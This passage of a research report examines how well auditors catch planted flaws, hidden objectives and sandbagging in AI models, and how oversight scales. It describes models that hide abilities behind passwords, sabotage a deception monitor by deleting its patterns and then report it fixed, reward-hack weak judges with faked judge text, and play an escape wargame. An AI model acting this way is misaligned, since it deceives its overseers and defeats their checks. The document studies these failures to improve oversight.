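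Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with 49% and GPT-5.2 Codex with 46%. Gemini raised false alarms on 17% of clean files and Codex on none. The benchmark is too small to show that Codex is much the better auditor, since it has only 33 tasks and only some of them involve clean files. Even zero false alarms on 33 different clean files would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

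The models of autumn 2026 would probably find far more of these backdoors, judging by SRE-Bench. It is harder to guess whether they would also raise fewer false alarms.

### Bugs that nobody planted

AI auditors have had their most impressive successes in finding accidental flaws. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. Attackers began trying to use them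 as soon as the details leaked.

The flaws had been in PHP since 2012, and human auditors had come very close to them. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov describes how five people, including Kirov, audited PHP for 57 days in 2024. They found two problems in the same part of the code and could make PHP crash at will. They suspected a worse consequence, but reported the crash as a way to knock a website offline. Their test server setup hid the worse consequence because it shuts down a crashed process immediately.

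PHP's developers then noticed signs of the deeper problem while fixing one of the reported bugs. Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that a small group of maintainers knew about the deeper problem long before the public did. But nobody could build a working attack, and every fix they considered broke something else, so they dealt with more urgent problems first. In 2026, three teams independently turned the defect into a working attack within six weeks.

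Kirov's team had the access, skill and time they needed and found the defect, but they misjudged how much it mattered, much as Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged the server backdoor. In both cases, somebody needed to question a suspicious piece of code further, and a second auditor with a list of everything the first had dismissed might have done so.

AI auditors can now find software flaws in bulk. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single automated run, which cost $1.2 million, found 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, estimates the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and notes that OpenAI used an unreleased model.

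The agents also built a working attack for each flaw, so there is little doubt that the flaws are real. Optimists about checking had this kind of easy confirmation in mind. Reports without a working attack can burden the people who receive them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week in which the company's engineers and AI models found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects, and warns that maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible-sounding false ones.

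### Why this doesn't settle the hostile case

A total of 948 flaws isn't enough to estimate how many remain. Two teams can estimate that by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 100 bugs, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's bugs, so its 80 are probably about 40% of all the bugs, which gives a total of about 200.

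This method works reasonably well for accidental bugs, though it underestimates the total if both teams find the same easy ones. If a designer also planted 50 flaws of a kind that neither team can find, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 200. Likewise, three teams finding the same PHP flaw is reassuring only about similar flaws.

A hostile designer can also avoid the kinds of flaw that auditors are good at finding. An auditor can confirm the PHP and Linux flaws by checking whether an attack works, but the hardest flaws in ASMR-Bench have no such test. They make an experiment misleading, and an auditor who points to the right design choice may still have to argue about whether it was wrong.

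*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI should replace people as reviewers of code. It concedes that a model may share blind spots with other models in its family, and that a hostile author can put text in the code to influence an AI reviewer. The paper recommends using several different models as reviewers and accepting code only when they agree. That should help if their blind spots differ, but one model that flags too much can then block everything.

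Large-scale bug hunts make sabotage harder for a designer who wants deniability. Such a designer has a reason to plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary security bug. If AI auditors find and fix nearly all bugs of that kind, they will remove the planted ones too, without having to distinguish them from accidental ones.

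## Experiments with behaviours planted in trained models

Nobody can read a trained model's weights line by line, so fixing every bug is impossible. If a model has a hidden trait, such as a habit of favouring one country's interests, auditors must infer it from the model's answers, training data or internal activity. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors do this. A red team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and a blue team then examines the model without knowing what the red team did. Researchers then check the blue team's conclusions against the red team's records.

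In these games, the red team is the designer and the model is the artifact. People choose the training methods used to hide the behaviour, so the games are weaker evidence about how well auditors would do against a model that plans its own concealment.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique used in the game was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to conceal something when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes in another role.

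Three out of four is a good result, but it comes from a single model that did have a planted behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

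The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always converse with the model under audit, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
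|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor that tries out many scenarios | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answers, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside any conversation, with the same help | 58.0% |

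In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report a slightly higher figure for conversation alone, about 37%. The last three techniques were no better than conversation when the agent had to write its own prompts, so most of the improvement came from the second AI.

These rates come from a setup that favoured the auditor. The agent knew that the model had a planted behaviour, and its list of ten guesses counted as a success even if nine were wrong. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms, but an agent that must always produce ten guesses would have made ten false ones about a model with nothing planted. Sixteen audits of one model produce up to 160 guesses that somebody has to test.

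The agent was also almost certainly more capable than the models it audited, since Llama 3.3 came out about ten months before Claude Haiku 4.5. Even with its best tool, it failed 42% of the time.

### Why useful evidence didn't help

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers examined their output directly but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

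Agents often didn't use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text technique without a second AI, the agent never tried it. When agents could force the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words it would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. The reports helped with a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 in 64 audits. But for a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. An overseer who adds a tool to an audit should therefore check whether the auditor neglects other useful work as a result.

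Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can label, picked out a part related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this change, but agents mistook it for flattery.

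Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to think of the right one. Their conclusion gives some support to both Christiano and Wentworth.

The tools were most useful when they gave the agent a new question to investigate. For example, ordinary conversation rarely exposed the bias of the model that favours Anthropic staff. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of two versions of this model. None of the tools that examine internal activity helped. Having the model write the user's messages works because this model can write its own trigger, so it would not work against a backdoor protected by a digital signature.

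### How the training method affects the audit

To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained one version of the model on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had shown the behaviour, and another on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. When asked, the models admitted to the behaviour surprisingly often, in about 51% of tests for those trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations.

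The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method gave the models evasive answers to copy. The stronger method also gave them their own earlier confessions as examples of what not to say, and reduced confessions to about 2% and 1%.

Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. For this second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

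The difference is even larger for the best tool, which averaged 58%. It succeeded in about 85% of audits of document-trained models, which implies only about 31% for the rest. This tool has the model continue plain text, so a model trained on documents about its own hidden behaviour may write another such document. A designer who wanted to hide a behaviour is unlikely to train the model on 40,000 descriptions of it, so 31% is probably the better guide to how the tool would perform against such a designer.

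Tools that read or alter internal activity followed the same pattern. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One exception was a document-trained model that was sceptical about AI regulation. Conversation alone revealed this scepticism in one of 16 audits. The sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15.

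### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and choose safeguards based on the results. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on these tests, could end up with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied whether auditors could detect this. A red team trained some models to sandbag and others to have odd but harmless habits, so that the auditors, called the blue team, couldn't win by suspecting every model.

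The final game had five models. Two were sandbagging:

- Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model unless the input began with a secret password.
- Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. Its password was the spacing in the list of available tools, where indenting by two spaces instead of the usual four restored its full ability.

One benign model, Baobab, overused double negatives. A second, Maple, sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look larger.

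The three or four people on the blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could question the models and study their internal activity, but not train them. They judged one model in five correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they would deploy.

Cedar deceived the auditors by making the kinds of mistakes a weak model makes. When the researchers asked how many musical instruments were in a list, the unlocked Cedar correctly answered 11. The locked Cedar counted "five trombones" as one instrument and answered eight. The small model made a similar mistake and answered six. An auditor who reads only the answers would take the locked Cedar's answer for an honest error. Mahran's theorem covers perfect imitation, but this game suggests that imperfect imitation can also deceive auditors.

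The blue team misjudged Yew for the opposite reason. Apart from its idle layers, Yew was identical to the original 8-billion-parameter model, which the team had as a trusted reference. But because Yew looked larger, the team expected it to perform better, so it treated Yew's ordinary failures as suspicious and gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging.

The best evidence came from probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The blue team trained them on examples in which the model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The red team wasn't allowed to train its models against the probes, and a designer free to do so might have defeated them completely.

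### Removing a flaw without detecting it

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model's score on the whole test rose. A model that already has the ability should improve more than one that has to learn it.

Cedar improved sharply, and the blue team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. But the team had no time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, and its suspicion of Oak fell from 93% to 49%. Two of its five final judgements were correct.

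The team's percentages also give a rough AUROC. In the first phase, the team rated the sandbagging model as more suspicious than the benign one in only two of six pairs, so the AUROC was 0.33, worse than guessing. In the second phase it was 0.58. Six pairs is a very small sample, and Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its percentages because the rules required at least 90% for a correct accusation.

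After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. One example was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full ability. The method was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because Baobab also gained ten points on a difficult science test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers apply this training before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

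This remedy is useful, but it requires correct solutions, which the blue team got from a more capable Claude model. An auditor weaker than the model under audit may have none. Developers also need a solution for each kind of test, because training on other tasks doesn't reliably restore an ability that a model hides as narrowly as Oak did. The method is also aimed at hidden abilities, and a model that secretly favours one side in political disputes has no low score for training to raise.

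### Saboteurs that didn't hide

In Anthropic's January 2026 test of its own audit, a person and an AI agent correctly identified three saboteurs and two benign models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. In one conversation, the user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for signs of deception. The model stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the program searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Another saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

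Even so, the AI agent working alone reported only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues had it produce about 2,100 conversations with each model. It nearly always recognised sabotage in an individual conversation, but its averages and overall summary did not reflect this. If 20 of the 2,100 conversations get a suspicion score of ten and the rest average three, for example, the overall average rises only from 3.00 to 3.07. The human auditor read the highest-scoring conversations and caught the other two saboteurs within the two-hour limit.

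The comparison models made the agent's task harder because they, too, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the agent had compared the three saboteurs with a released model, it would have been able to identify them all from the averages alone. An overseer can avoid the averaging problem with fairly little effort by always reading the worst cases.

This doesn't work for sabotage that looks like honest error. If a model writes slightly worse code for one customer, no single conversation is proof of sabotage, and an auditor has to compare average quality across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents make such comparisons effectively.

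| Experiment | How the designer hid the trait | Benign models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's saboteurs | Not at all | 2 | All five models judged correctly |
| Sandbagging, practice game | Little effort | 3 | One of two caught, no false alarms |
| Sandbagging, final game | Imitation of a weaker model | 3, two with odd habits | One of five judged correctly, then two |
| Marks and colleagues | Training to conceal the objective | None | Three of four teams found it |
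| AuditBench | Training not to confess | None | 35.5% with conversation, 58.0% with the best tool |

The two sandbagging games are the fairest comparison, since the same project ran both. In the practice game, the red team made only a token effort to win, and the blue team did fairly well in 40 person-hours. In the final game, the blue team had four times as long for the first phase and did much worse. The red team had changed both the sandbagging models and the benign ones, so it's unclear which change mattered more. The results suggest that an audit's success against open misbehaviour is weak evidence of how it would do against a designer who has prepared for the audit.

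### Are planted traits like natural ones?

Researchers plant traits so they know what an auditor should find, but traits that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues mention evidence that brief training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A trait that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out and lack this mark. Taylor and colleagues add that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to restore than one a model withholds in pursuit of a goal.

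Planting can also make a trait harder to find. Cedar and Oak had learned to perform badly without reasoning about it, so there was no such reasoning for an auditor to read. A model that sandbagged to serve some plan might have to reason through the plan, and today's models often do much of their reasoning in readable text. But such a model could also detect the audit and adapt to it, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

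These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so neither 58% nor two out of five is a reliable estimate of the catch rate for natural traits. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that audits are harder when a model is better trained not to confess, seem more likely to carry over to natural traits. The planted traits more closely resemble behaviours that a developer, or an AI system training its successor, installs deliberately, because the red teams also installed theirs deliberately.

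Checking the training data instead of the finished model may not prevent this. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Whether audits will get harder

Auditors currently benefit from features of AI systems that developers may not preserve. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts to identify more than 20 ways oversight might weaken. For example, models might do more of their reasoning without writing it down, store memories in a form people can't read, or keep changing their weights after release. Models that recognise tests and behave differently in them already threaten some audits. The report concludes that oversight will probably get worse unless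 developers intervene, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate.

Taylor (2026), who is first author on both this report and the sandbagging study, personally considers current oversight fairly decent. Taylor also observes that the hardest traits to catch are usually those the model cannot describe, such as an isolated backdoor. This is a problem for auditors who rely on questioning the model, because a designer can install such a trait deliberately.

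Auditors who could read a model's internal activity would not need it to confess, but the tools for this are still unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to fully explain models to more immediate safety work. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

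Anthropic has spent years working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and already runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey judges that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the results of AuditBench and the sandbagging games, where similar tools sometimes revealed what auditors had missed in conversation and sometimes misled them. A developer can still use the tools to decide which conversations a person should read, since a false alarm there wastes only a few minutes. To clear a model for release on their evidence alone, a developer would need to know how often the tools miss flaws, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

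## Experiments that vary the gap between designer and auditor

In ASMR-Bench, the AI designer and its auditors were about equally capable, and in AuditBench the auditor was almost certainly more capable than the designer. To learn what happens as a designer becomes more capable than its auditor, researchers need a way to measure the gap between them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo rating from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the designer's rating is *D* and the auditor's is *A*, the auditor wins with probability

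1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400)).

An auditor with the same rating as the designer wins half the time. One rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models from early 2025 or before. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They had the models play four games against each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as saboteur and one as overseer. They then fitted lines showing how much each game rating rises with general ability.

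They expect these lines to flatten at both ends. In a simple test game, players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models all play badly, even if some are slightly more capable than others. Once a model has worked out that it should always stop at 1, 6, 11 or 16, more ability doesn't help it. Overseers would like more tasks with a ceiling like this, and checking a Lean proof is probably the closest they have.

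### Four games

| Game | What the saboteur tries to do | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive until only one of the five villagers is left | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a backdoor in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the best result, but it is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are also extrapolations, because the strongest model was only 274 points ahead of the weakest.

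The backdoor game is closest to this report's question. The saboteur altered a correct program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on one input the saboteur chose. The overseer then read the code, without comments, and said whether it contained a backdoor. Saboteurs' ratings rose faster with general ability than overseers' ratings did, but stronger saboteurs won more mostly because their backdoors worked more often. A working backdoor was no more likely to escape notice if a stronger model had written it.

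So this game gives little evidence that models were getting better at concealment, at least over the range tested. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would have won every time.

The wargames are harder to interpret because a win depended partly on what one model treated as plausible in a story. That model narrated the events and decided who had won, while two others played an AI system trying to escape and its monitor. The narrator kept reusing the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the games.

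### One large step or several small ones

The gap could be split into smaller steps, with a trusted model overseeing one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees a stronger one still. The success rates in the table above are for whichever number of steps works best.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. In an even game, an overseer and a saboteur of equal general ability each win half the time. In the other game below, the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability.

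| Number of steps | Chance that all succeed, even game | Chance that all succeed, game favouring the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the even game, no step can have more than a 50% chance of success, so adding steps only lowers the overall chance. In the second game, each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step. If the gap and the overseer's advantage are both 800 points, using four steps raises the chance of success from 50% to 88%.

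In Mafia, debate and the wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than saboteurs did, so chains with more steps became worth using as the gap grew. In the backdoor game, two steps were best for some gaps, but for larger gaps a single step was best, even though it had a poor chance of success.

The calculation makes the big assumption that a model can serve as a trusted overseer once its own overseer has won. Developers who catch a saboteur know not to use it, but they still have to produce an honest model of the same strength before taking the next step. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could make errors better or worse.

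### Critics and honest mistakes

Most trials of AI assistance for weaker judges use answers that are wrong by accident. In an early example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. Evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on errors that AI models had made naturally. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

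*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debates between strong models, judged by weaker ones. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had been randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

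More recent work helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argue for its answer. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the answer was right. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

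| Designer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4, which could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

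The gap in ability doesn't explain this pattern by itself. The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap, about nine points, but the critic helped in only one of them. The critic's effect depended on whether it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge then checked its claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in at most 31% when there was one. With a critic, it seems to have relied on summarising the critic's claims. With only five pairs, this explanation is only a promising hypothesis.

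Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An overseer who wants one verdict per artifact could therefore save money by asking for a single independent criticism.

Weak judges may also find an argument between two clever models hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested the same two AI advisers with judges of different strengths. When the advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The collaborative format is useful for weak judges if both advisers are honest, but it seems like a bad idea if one of them has planted a flaw, because it encourages them to agree.

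### When somebody wants to mislead the judge

A model can learn to mislead a judge without being told to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. After a while, the answers got worse even as the rewards kept rising. Partway through training, about 90% of the answers contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or another participant.

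Kenton and colleagues then added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts got worse faster. Letting the designer reply to the critic made up for much of the loss.

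The critic also cheated. It won almost every time by writing at length when it had no word limit, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players.

The closest they came to planting a flaw was telling the designer to give wrong answers on purpose. It did so at first, and occasionally revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then removed the behaviour, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. That is mildly encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is a weak substitute for a hidden aim. A model with such an aim could solve every problem during training and act on the aim only later.

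People have judged debates as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Hearing only one side didn't help. The improvement is real, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is small enough that 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

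Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the group procedures significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy.

Human judges also have to cope with how persuasive AI has become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. On questions of British policy, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

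The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to.

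These conversations were about politics and had no opponent, and an auditor who can run the code is in a stronger position than a voter. Still, the results suggest that overseers should limit how much a designer can say in its own defence. Overseers could also withhold the designer's arguments from the auditor, as Sumner did with the reviewing copies of Claude. Elasky and colleagues found that one-sided advocacy made judges more likely to approve an answer whether or not it was right. But a strict word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

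### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Researchers who measure how far two auditors share blind spots have to account for how often two good models would agree anyway. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their errors independently. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

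Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every answer. They compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers, though the researchers don't know why.

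They also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

Later studies have estimated how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, 100 such judges would be equivalent to 2.5, and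 a larger panel would never be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models' answers to some of those 51 may be defensible, since the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Adding copies of a single model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 study of AI juries, reports that accuracy rose from 46.3% with one small Qwen model to 47.5% with three copies and 48.2% with five.

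*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, so using different companies' models could reduce shared errors. It may not help much among the strongest models, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9.

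The larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models are often wrong. A majority vote is probably the wrong rule for planted flaws, since one auditor is enough if it can demonstrate the flaw.

Suppose two auditors each miss half of all planted flaws. If their misses are independent, 25% of flaws get past both. This rises to 27% if their misses have a correlation of 0.07, and to 39% if the correlation is 0.56. If the designer privately tests its flaws on the first auditor and submits only those that get through, an independent second auditor would still catch half of them, but one with a correlation of 0.56 would catch only 22%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlations for planted flaws. They suggest that overseers should keep at least one auditor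 that is unlike the others and that the designer can't practise on, even if it is fairly weak.

### Designers beyond every auditor

No experiment has tested a designer far more capable than every available auditor. In these trials, researchers chose weak judges or handicapped the ones they used, although stronger judges existed. Handicapping a judge also imitates a stronger designer imperfectly, because a model restricted to 50 words overlooks mistakes that a person would see, while a much stronger designer might use methods that no person or model understands.

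The choice of critic is another problem. In the trials by Elasky and colleagues and in the debate training at Google DeepMind, the critic was the same model as the designer. This works well when the flaws are honest mistakes, because the critic is as capable as the designer and has no reason to hide them. But if the designer is hostile and much more capable than every other model, the only equally capable critic is a copy of it, which may share its aim. An independent critic would be weaker and might be no better than the judge at spotting the flaw.

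Researchers could test part of this once a far more capable designer exists, using the same rule as the backdoor game. The saboteur in that game had to hand over the input that triggered its backdoor, so the researchers could confirm the flaw was real even if every overseer had missed it. But a designer with a hidden aim could plant flaws that are easy to find during the test and save its best methods for later.
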